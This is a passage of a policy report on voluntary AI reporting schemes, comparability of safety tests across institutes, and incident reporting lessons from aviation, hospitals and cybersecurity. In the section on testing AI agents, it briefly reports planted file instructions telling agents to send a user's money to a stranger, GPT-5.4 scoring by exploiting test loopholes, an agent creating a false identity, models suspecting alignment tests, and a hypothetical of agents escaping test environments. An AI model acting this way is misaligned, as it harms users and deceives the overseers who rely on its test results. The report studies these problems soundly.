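The form let each organisation choose what its report covered. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models, and ten combined the two. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, organisations that put AI systems to use. If one supplier reports a company-wide testing policy and another describes how it tested a single model, a hospital choosing between them can't tell from these answers whose product is safer.

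Part of the problem was the wording of the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. Companies tended to confirm that they had policies on privacy without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. Most reports did not clearly separate existing practices from planned ones. Organisations described attacking their own systems to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or other results. This is a serious gap for anyone drafting a standard, because the reports show that a practice exists but not whether it works.

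Some of the most experienced organisations, which develop foundation models (large models that other companies build products on), gave short answers and linked to documents they had already published. Smaller organisations, which had fewer documents to link to, more often answered within the form.

Participants still found the exercise useful. Several told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. A company can get these benefits even if nobody outside the company reads its report.

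### The 2026 revision

The OECD piloted a revised form with organisations from seven countries and launched it as version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 (OECD (2026)). In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, respondents first select one or more roles (model developer, application developer or deployer) so that they can concentrate on the questions relevant to them. Structured questions have replaced open-ended ones, and the form now covers AI agents. Participants in the first round had asked for structured answers and separate tracks for different roles, so their experience influenced the revision.

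*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) considers the new version an improvement, but points out that it still doesn't ask which AI risks an organisation faces or which precaution addresses which risk. If a bank reported staff training, human review and access controls, a reader wouldn't know whether the bank was worried about fraud, discrimination or leaked data, or whether any of its precautions would help. The OECD could borrow a solution from ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that caused the dispute in Europe's committee. That standard requires an organisation to list every control and justify including or excluding it.

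By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports from the 2026 round, for a total of 60 reports from 44 organisations. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. That is a respectable rate for a voluntary form, since these organisations already knew how much work it involved. Amazon and SoftBank were among the nine that had not yet reported again.

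More than 50 organisations had promised to complete the new form when it was launched, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by that date. Mistral was among those without one. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some of the missing reports may be late.

The new questions should make it easier to compare organisations with each other, but harder to compare an organisation's 2026 answers with its earlier ones. The OECD has begun analysing the new reports in a series of posts, starting with *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*. If it keeps the main questions stable, later rounds could show whether practices are changing.

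### The Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI

The European Commission had earlier run a larger, looser trial. In April 2019, an expert group it had appointed published ethics guidelines with a draft checklist covering seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. From 26 June to 1 December, anyone interested could try the checklist and comment through online questionnaires. The organisers also interviewed selected companies in depth.

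More than 350 participants sent feedback. The Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI describes them as organisations that had tested the list, but the Commission has also called them stakeholders, so the total may include some who gave an opinion without applying the list to a real system. Even those who did apply it worked on different products, so their answers couldn't show whether one requirement was harder to meet than another.

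The white paper focused mostly on what the feedback showed about existing law, which already reflected several of the requirements but in many industries did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. This was useful to legislators, but it gives little information about which questions companies found unclear or too expensive to answer.

The expert group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020, together with an online tool. Organisations use the list to assess themselves, and can choose the questions that suit their system and add others. This makes the list easy to adapt, but two companies can complete it without producing comparable results.

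The voluntary pilot had its greatest influence a year later, when the Commission used it as part of its case for a binding law. When it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Commission argued that the requirements for high-risk systems were already "state-of-the-art for many diligent operators" and derived from guidelines that more than 350 organisations had piloted.

The trial only weakly supported that argument. It showed that interested organisations could work through a list of questions when they faced no penalty for bad answers. It did not measure what compliance would cost companies that had no interest in volunteering, and a law has to cover those companies too.

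### Spain's sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a product or a rule under a regulator's supervision. Spain and the European Commission presented plans for an AI sandbox in June 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. Spain set the terms in Royal Decree 817/2023. In 2025, the Spanish government selected twelve high-risk AI systems from fields such as biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure and medical diagnostics. Their providers applied the Act's requirements with official guidance and assessed their own compliance.

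In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published 16 non-binding guides developed through the sandbox. Two introduce the law, thirteen explain particular duties such as risk management, record-keeping and incident reporting, and the last is a manual for a set of checklists.

Of the three trials, Spain's was the best suited to producing implementation evidence, because companies had to apply the rules to actual products. A company that has to set up records of what its system does may discover that its software doesn't log some of the events the law covers, or that storing the records is expensive. It might not discover these problems by answering a questionnaire about whether it keeps records.

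The trial's twelve systems were spread over so many fields that each field had only a few. If the provider of a recruitment tool struggled with the rules on data quality, the cause could have been the rules, the product or the company's inexperience. Drafters could more easily tell which if several providers of recruitment tools had taken part.

The trial also came too late to change the AI Act's requirements. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, before Spain had chosen the participants, so their experience could improve only the guidance. The EU has since deferred the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later. This gives other companies time to use the guides, but Spain may also have to revise the guides as the remaining harmonised standards appear. The best evidence of their value would come from companies outside the sandbox that tried to comply using only the guides.

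### Who volunteers

Organisations that join these trials are probably better prepared than those that stay away. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that 32% of the top 100 did not acknowledge any AI risks. They estimate the figure at 62% for the top 1,000. A company that has never written about its AI risks would find the Hiroshima form much harder to complete than one with a safety team and written policies.

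Government recruitment also seems to affect who takes part. No French organisations reported in the first Hiroshima round, but France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and accounted for ten of that year's 35 reports. Japan, which started the process, had the most reports in the first round. The United Kingdom and Italy had none in either round. Any comparison between countries would therefore partly measure how strongly each government had encouraged its companies to report.

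Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that advised on the form's design had reported in the first round. Meta still had not reported by November 2026.

The OECD has responded by widening participation, with a form designed for deployers and smaller organisations as well as large model developers. This will make the reports more varied, but the new participants are volunteers too. To estimate the bias this causes, the OECD could invite a random sample of companies to complete the form and record how many refuse, how long the others take and where any give up. It would learn more about the burden on ordinary companies from even 50 companies chosen this way than from another 50 volunteers.

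### Checking the answers

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation submitting a Hiroshima report is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true, but the organisation must attest that they are. The OECD can remove an organisation from the list of participants if someone discovers that its answers are false or that its conduct doesn't match them.

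The OECD tells readers that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, and Ema and colleagues suggest that external audits might work better outside the Hiroshima process. One reason to separate them is that a voluntary scheme that investigated its participants might soon have very few, especially if companies outside the scheme faced no investigation.

Participants also objected strongly when Ema and colleagues showed them a sample ranking of the reports. They worried that a company that admits to a weakness could score below one that hides it. The concern is legitimate, but Bogen and colleagues note that companies may also resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. Both motives lead to the same objection, so it is impossible to tell from the objection alone which matters more.

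Bogen and colleagues propose that each report state which parts an outsider has audited, who did the work and what they found. Readers could then give more weight to those parts without the OECD judging anybody. The OECD could also run spot checks. It already reserves the right to request non-public supporting information, so it could select one answer from each of ten reports and ask for evidence in confidence. For example, a company that claims to have an incident response plan could show the plan and the date of its last exercise. The OECD would have to change its policy of not assessing substance, but the work would be modest.

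Self-assessment also limits the other two trials. Users of the Commission's checklist judge their own systems. Officials supervised the participants in Spain, which makes the results more credible, but a provider's assessment of its own compliance still isn't the same as an independent inspection.

### The burden on small firms

The OECD estimated that the seven-section Hiroshima form takes about three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily an organisation can find the information and coordinate its answers. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had mainly reorganised public material, while others had to collect new information and prepare extra documents. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the process to the departments whose help they needed.

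Ema and colleagues interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven from Japan and four from the United States. Most were large companies. They approached the other eight, including Fayston and the German start-up KYP.ai, but could not arrange interviews. The findings therefore reflect coordination inside big companies more than the difficulties of a firm with five employees.

Small firms that report may have unusual reasons to do so. Bogen and colleagues found that some used their reports partly as promotion, and that the consulting firm Data Privacy and AI described the advice it gives clients. A firm that sells compliance services can win enough business from its report to justify the few hours spent on the form. A small company that makes scheduling software benefits less from reporting and may have nobody who understands the questions.

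When it launched version 2.0, the OECD said that the simpler process would particularly help small and medium-sized firms (OECD (2026)). Sorting questions by role should save them time, because a firm that only uses other companies' models no longer has to work through pages about training one. Publishing completion times for organisations of different sizes would show how much time it saves.

Bogen and colleagues report that small application providers often know little about the models they build on, so they struggle to answer questions about data quality and risk. Shortening the form would not solve this problem, because the providers would still lack information that the model's developer has not disclosed.

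## Trials of common safety tests

Companies use the Hiroshima form to describe how they manage risk, while safety tests measure what their AI systems do. Before writing a test into a standard, drafters need to know whether two competent testers would get roughly the same result for the same system, and whether that result predicts harm once people use the system. Trials since 2024 have produced good evidence about whether tests are repeatable but very little about whether they predict harm.

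### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 deployers, including banks, hospitals and Changi Airport, worked with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were from Singapore, and the others came from eight other jurisdictions.

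Some deployers chose their own testers, and the foundation matched the rest with testers. Every application had to use at least one large language model and be live or intended for launch. Testers had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application. They also had to test the whole application, because a chatbot with a sound model can still give bad answers if it retrieves the wrong document.

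Each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and inaccurate answers were the most common concern. The pair then chose a measure, found or created test data, and decided who or what would grade the answers. The organisers did not ask for the results because they wanted to learn how people design and run tests. This may have made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it also means outsiders can't tell how many of the 17 applications performed well.

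### From risk to result at a hospital

Changi General Hospital built an application that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of a patient's polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the hospital wanted to use the application widely without staff checking every summary. Errors could harm patients, and the hospital wasn't sure its existing automatic score would detect them. A general summarisation score may give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

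The testing firm SoftServe replaced the single score with several checks:

1. Medical experts and hospital staff prepared the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised reports.
2. A program compared the eight facts from the application with the experts' facts.
3. It compared the application's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
4. It also checked whether the application's recommendation followed from its own facts under the guidelines.

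The work took about 30 hours. The scores are confidential, but the partners published some of their findings. The application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. For example, it might miscount a patient's small polyps but still recommend an early check-up because it had correctly identified a large one. A test of the recommendation alone would have missed the error, which could change the recommendation for another patient.

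The test itself had faults because the program that applied the guidelines didn't cover some unusual cases. SoftServe also concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real reports.

### What participants learned and wanted

Finding or creating suitable test data was a major difficulty in 13 of the 17 cases. Ready-made tests were of little use except for general problems such as offensive content, so most pairs built their own. Many spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four weeks, and most ran only a few hundred test cases.

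Tests of this size easily miss rare failures. If an application fails once in every 1,000 uses, a test with 300 cases has a 74% chance of finding no failures. Specialists can underestimate how many cases are needed. In a guest article in the main report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI says it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. It actually takes about 92,000, and a test with 10,000 prompts would miss the failure 37% of the time.

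Most pairs used a language model to grade at least some answers, because people can't read thousands of them. The main report recommends checking these AI graders against human experts and testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output, as SoftServe did.

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants wanted common standards for choosing, running and interpreting tests. Ideally, two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Participants also wanted more automation and an accreditation scheme for testers. Testing firms have a commercial interest in accreditation, which could bring them customers and keep out new competitors. But the lack of common standards was a real problem, because nobody could have compared the pilot's 17 sets of results even if the deployers had published them.

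In January 2026, Singapore issued version 1.0 of IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines. It draws on the pilot, industry workshops and comments from more than 60 companies. The consultation draft covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack.

Companies can run the Starter Kit's tests with Moonshot, free software from the AI Verify Foundation that rates an application from A to E. In the example in the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, OpenAI's GPT-4o grades the answers and the user chooses how many prompts to run. Two companies could therefore both advertise an A after running very different numbers of prompts.

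### Three institutes test one model

Government AI institutes have studied comparability more directly by testing the same models. Their international network began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). For its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public question sets. The table gives two sets of scores from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

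| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's initial score was 6.5 points below that of the United States. The institutes shared their code and records, and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final answer. If a model solves a problem but reaches the length limit before stating the result, a program will mark it wrong.

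The institutes deliberately wrote different reading prompts. Singapore and the UK gave basic instructions, while the US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining its prompt. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK score, although both institutes tested the same model. Someone who saw only the scores might have assumed the US had tested a better model.

### Testing AI agents

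Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third and largest exercise tested AI agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

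In the fraud and leaks part, two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed these by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a hidden trap, such as a file containing instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. Human reviewers passed one agent on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%.

Two other models graded the same behaviour. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, and in one case they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Because these errors are so common, a difference of a few points between two AI-graded scores means very little.

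The hacking part used two models and two sets of puzzles, Cybench and the easier Intercode. The institutes gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle, then changed one setting at a time.

- **Prompts:** Adding instructions to reason step by step lowered one model's Intercode score from 67.5% to 62.0%, but a broader statistical analysis found no significant effect from prompts.
- **Tools:** Removing a tool for running code had little effect overall, because the agents found other ways to run it. They used far more computing effort to do so.
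- **Attempts:** The two models solved 49% and 57% of the Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not in others, so a single attempt could easily mislead.
- **Randomness:** Raising the setting that makes a model's output more random hurt one model and barely affected the other. The detailed results and the list of key findings disagree about which model it hurt.

The institutes also found errors in the tests. One Intercode puzzle named a file incorrectly, which caused four of a model's ten attempts to fail. Signs of technical faults appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of those attempts may therefore have failed because of problems with the test rather than the model's lack of ability.

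Conclusions about one model may not apply to the next. In this exercise, doubling the limit on tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in a later British test of hacking skills, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest limit.

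### Why the settings must match

Such differences add up quickly, as an invented example shows. A laboratory gives a model 100 hacking tasks. With a basic prompt, no tools and one attempt per task, the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks and no chance of solving the rest, so a strict grader would count 20 successes on average. The laboratory then changes the settings one at a time, keeping each change.

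| Change | Effect | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 tasks within reach, 50% chance on each | 20 |
| Clearer prompt | Chance rises to 60% | 24 |
| Access to tools | 60 tasks within reach | 36 |
| Three attempts, with one success enough | Chance of at least one success is 93.6% | 56 |
| Lenient grader | A quarter of the 44 failures count as successes | 67 |

The same model can score 20 or 67, depending on the test settings. Suppose that one laboratory publishes the score of 20, and another tests a rival model under the most generous settings and gets a score of 50. The rival would look far more dangerous, even though the first model would score 67 under those settings.

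The way of counting attempts also has to match how the model will be used. If the model had to succeed three times out of three, its expected score with the strict grader would fall from 56 to 13. Counting any success makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can keep trying, but a hospital that needs every summary to be right should count only consistent success.

### What the institutes agreed

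UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus that the network announced after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Members agreed, for example, that testers should state their purpose in advance, report their methods and uncertainty, and check for errors even when resources are limited. NIST (2026) calls this a "preliminary consensus" that reflects many of the American institute's efforts.

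The network's first guidance document followed in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on an American draft and recommends always using the same graders and scoring rules when comparing models. Prompts and other settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another.

Adjusting prompts can lead to overfitting, where a prompt suits the test questions but works less well on others. The guidance therefore recommends refining prompts on one set of questions and reporting results from a separate set. Its suggested starting point is 70–80% of the questions for refinement and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should also check AI graders against human judgements, keep full records and report how uncertain their results are.

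This guidance addresses many of the problems from the joint exercises, but only for fairly simple tests. It doesn't cover tests of AI agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, measures of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or how to interpret results. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

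Members have not settled what testers should do first when money is short, or how much detail they can safely publish. The French institute suggests starting with light tests and doing more thorough ones only if the first results are relevant to a decision. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible, except for details that would help someone misuse a model or let developers train on the test questions.

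### Tests between companies

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the findings that August. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more mistakes, a difference that a single score for correct answers would not show.

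The exchange showed that direct competitors can examine each other's models and publish unflattering results. But each company chose its own tests and knew its own models best, so the findings don't provide a fair ranking.

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, deals with this problem by asking evaluators to state whether they are testing the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each model. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest realistic setup, including a suitable harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work).

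The playbook also shows how much a score can depend on whether evaluators check what the model did. METR's first analysis suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests. When METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least one run with Codex, its coding agent, and suggests Codex's open-source version as a common harness for coding tests. Using it would be convenient, but a harness built by one competitor may suit its own models best. Drafters of a standard could require results from two harnesses made by different organisations and treat a ranking of models as reliable only if it is the same in both.

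Evaluators can use good methods without being independent. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call on AI companies to use evaluators that the companies don't own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. The signatories also want evaluators to control what they publish and never to accept payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would help the companies that must engage auditors by the end of December 2026.

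### A safety label

In February 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops common tests for AI, announced an assurance programme based on AILuminate, its safety benchmark for language models. The programme would let developers take practice tests while building a model and an official test to get verified results. MLCommons would turn the results into a risk label for buyers without technical training, such as a bank's purchasing staff.

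The official tests would use private questions, which would make it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. But outsiders can't easily check the quality of questions they can't see, so they would have to trust MLCommons or an independent reviewer. Developers could also learn from practice tests how to improve the score without making the model much safer in other situations.

A simple label would help buyers only if it came with information about the test. A model might earn a good label in English with all its safeguards on, then perform badly in another language or in an application that gives it access to customers' records. MLCommons plans versions for different regions, languages and industries, which would partly address this problem. Its partners include Google and Microsoft, whose own models could carry the label, and KPMG, which sells assurance services.

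### Repeatable scores and real harm

The four questions from the start of the report give different answers for each of these efforts.

| Effort | Was it finished? | Were results comparable? | Did it change a standard or guidance? | Did use continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore pilot | Yes | No, because each pair tested a different application in its own way | Yes, it informed the voluntary Starter Kit | The organisers recruited members for a further round |
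| Institutes' joint exercises | Yes, all three | Partly, and more so after the institutes aligned their methods | The 2026 guidance addresses many of the same problems | Yes, with further exercises and new work on agents |
| OpenAI and Anthropic exchange | Yes | Only partly, because each company chose its own tests | No clear effect | One exchange in 2025 |
| AILuminate assurance programme | Announced in 2026 | This is the aim | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

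The best evidence for repeatability is the mathematics test, on which three institutes' final results were within two points of each other. The questions were simple and had definite answers, but the institutes still needed weekly meetings and access to each other's code to reach that agreement. Agents' work is harder to score consistently because an agent can take many routes to a result, and even human reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an agent's behaviour was safe.

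None of these trials checked whether systems with worse scores later caused more harm, and some of their findings suggest the link could be weak. In the agent exercise, models were often less able to carry out harmful tasks in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute concluded that this reflected poorer skills rather than better safeguards, and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved.

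Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Some agents in the exercise noticed that they were in a simulation, and one created a false identity while advising the user to use such simulations ethically. The evaluation firm Apollo Research looked for deliberate underperformance by GPT-5.5 and found little sign of it. But in 52% of the samples, the model's reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, according to OpenAI's playbook. Good behaviour in such cases is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

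Singapore's 17 applications could help researchers study the link between test scores and harm. Deployers could record how often staff correct an application's answers and how often errors reach customers or patients, then compare those figures with the original test results. Each application would need its own forecast because they do such different work. If SoftServe's test predicted five wrong recommendations per 100 reports and doctors later found about five, the hospital would have good reason to trust the test. If doctors found 15, the hospital would need to improve the test before using it to replace human checks.

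## What other industries' records show

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's pilots.

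AI companies have a similar problem when a weakness in one developer's model also affects its rivals. Aviation and other older industries have spent decades trying to solve it, long enough for researchers to measure some of the results.

### How pilots report near misses

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, ran its own reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to punish the people it wanted to hear from would discourage them from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA to take over. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

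NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles a report from, for example, a pilot who taxied onto a runway without permission but hurt nobody. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone her for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify her, returns the part of the form with her name as proof that she reported, and destroys the original.

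If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. She gets this protection only if she sent the report within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. It doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or events that show a lack of competence.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began and about 8,800 a month in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports, over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and NASA issued 36 alerts. That is about one alert for every 250 reports, so most of the work is reading reports that don't lead to one.

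NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends alerts to organisations that can. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for part of the taxiway. Reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activities in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

These examples show that reports lead to repairs, but not how many crashes the reports prevent. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know this. Flying has also become safer for other reasons, such as better aircraft and training. As with AI incident databases, the number of reports is a poor guide to how often things go wrong.

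### Warnings that nobody put together

Collecting many incident reports doesn't help if the people who could act on them miss the pattern. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The board's chair told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal.

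The FAA had mostly reviewed such events one at a time to see whether someone had broken a rule. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an investigator told the NTSB board that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The board concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time.

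An office that receives AI incident reports could make the same mistake. If it checks only whether each report meets the legal definition of an incident, it could process every report correctly and not notice that five companies' agents have escaped through the same kind of test environment.

### Harm that hospitals miss

US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, must track harm to patients. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) tested how well they do this by first looking for harm independently. Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspector general then asked hospitals about 266 of these events.

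The hospitals had recorded only 94 of the patient harm events and investigated 17, TechTarget reports. They had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded the remaining 16%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that staff often didn't regard an event as harm, or didn't normally record events of that type.

An earlier review, in 2012, found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. Hospitals have probably improved since then, but the earlier figure covered only incident reporting systems, while the newer one also counts events found through other monitoring.

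Legal duties have not ended underreporting. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to Medicare or state authorities, but reported only five (33%). They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 (9%). This suggests that a duty helps, although the numbers are small and the events that hospitals had to report were probably more serious.

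An auditor searching AI companies' logs for unreported incidents would have a harder job than the inspector general, because AI researchers still disagree about what counts as an incident, whereas doctors can usually recognise an infection or a fall in a patient's records. Even in medicine, the inspector general recommended a common classification of harm, which the responsible agencies agreed to but have not yet put in place.

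### Seven choices in designing a system

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From these cases and earlier research, they identified seven choices that designers of such systems have to make. The table applies them to ASRS and to California's AI law, SB 53.

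| Choice | Main options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, workers, users or others, to a government or private body | Aviation workers, to NASA | Developers and the public, to a state emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger developed | Hazard, dangerous situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
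| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Anonymised summaries and possible enforcement |

An incident reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A pilot will describe her own mistake more freely if the people reading her report can't punish her, but a regulator needs a company's name to hold it responsible. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursued both learning and accountability, and they suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems.

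A learning system can also draw on near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that healthcare has up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm.

Mandatory reporting systems have had some measurable success. One cited study found that consumers made 10.1% fewer complaints about identity theft, on average, in states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. But how the law is worded matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

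The nine cases can't show how often reporting systems succeed, because Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established ones. But they also describe a failure. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's ASRS for the railways and also had NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Having a neutral organisation run the system is therefore not enough to make companies take part.

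Wei and Heim doubt that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete strongly and have been reluctant to share technical details, while harm from their models can occur in almost any industry. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies.

ASRS mainly protects individuals from losing their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose, but they may fear being fired or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Companies fear lawsuits, which the FAA's promise doesn't address. An AI version would therefore need different protections, and it might work better if engineers could report without asking their employers.

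### Combining three kinds of report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, CSET, Georgetown University, 2024) proposes that governments combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and other groups, and reports from the public. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, for example, the developer may not know until the patient or a doctor complains. An engineer may notice a near miss that no law requires the company to report.

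One argument for mandatory reporting is based on a comparison from New York. Hospitals there reported 11,028 harmful events to a mandatory state system between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. But the national system concentrated on deaths and other severe harm, so its narrower scope probably explains part of the gap.

The effect on safety is also uncertain. New York used its reports to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or body part. Such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

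CSET's proposal also includes common categories for incidents, automatic data collection and an independent agency to investigate serious cases. The agency would be modeled on the NTSB, which can investigate a crash but cannot punish the airline. Such an agency would suit AI well because the causes of failures are often unclear. However, it would need engineers who understand the latest AI models, and most of them work for the companies it would investigate.

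### Sharing between cybersecurity rivals

In 1999, American banks set up a centre for sharing information about cyberattacks, and other industries followed with their own. The members compete for customers but face many of the same attackers. A bank that recognises a fraudulent email can send the others the sender's address and the malicious file without revealing anything about its products.

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closer comparison for AI developers because its members sell competing security products. Members must contribute information as well as receive it, a requirement similar to the reciprocity rule Kolt and colleagues propose for AI. Such a rule is easier to enforce in cybersecurity, because a company can show its contribution with a list of malicious files.

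According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), this US law gives companies a safe harbour for sharing cybersecurity information and protects them from antitrust claims, but they must first remove personal information. Inspectors' recent reviews found no cases of participants sharing personal information in violation of the law.

The Act also led to an automated government system that sends warning signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, to participants' computers. Most of these warnings come from government agencies, so the system is weak evidence that legal protection persuades companies to contribute. The system also depended heavily on a few sources. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of warnings fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because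 one federal agency stopped contributing.

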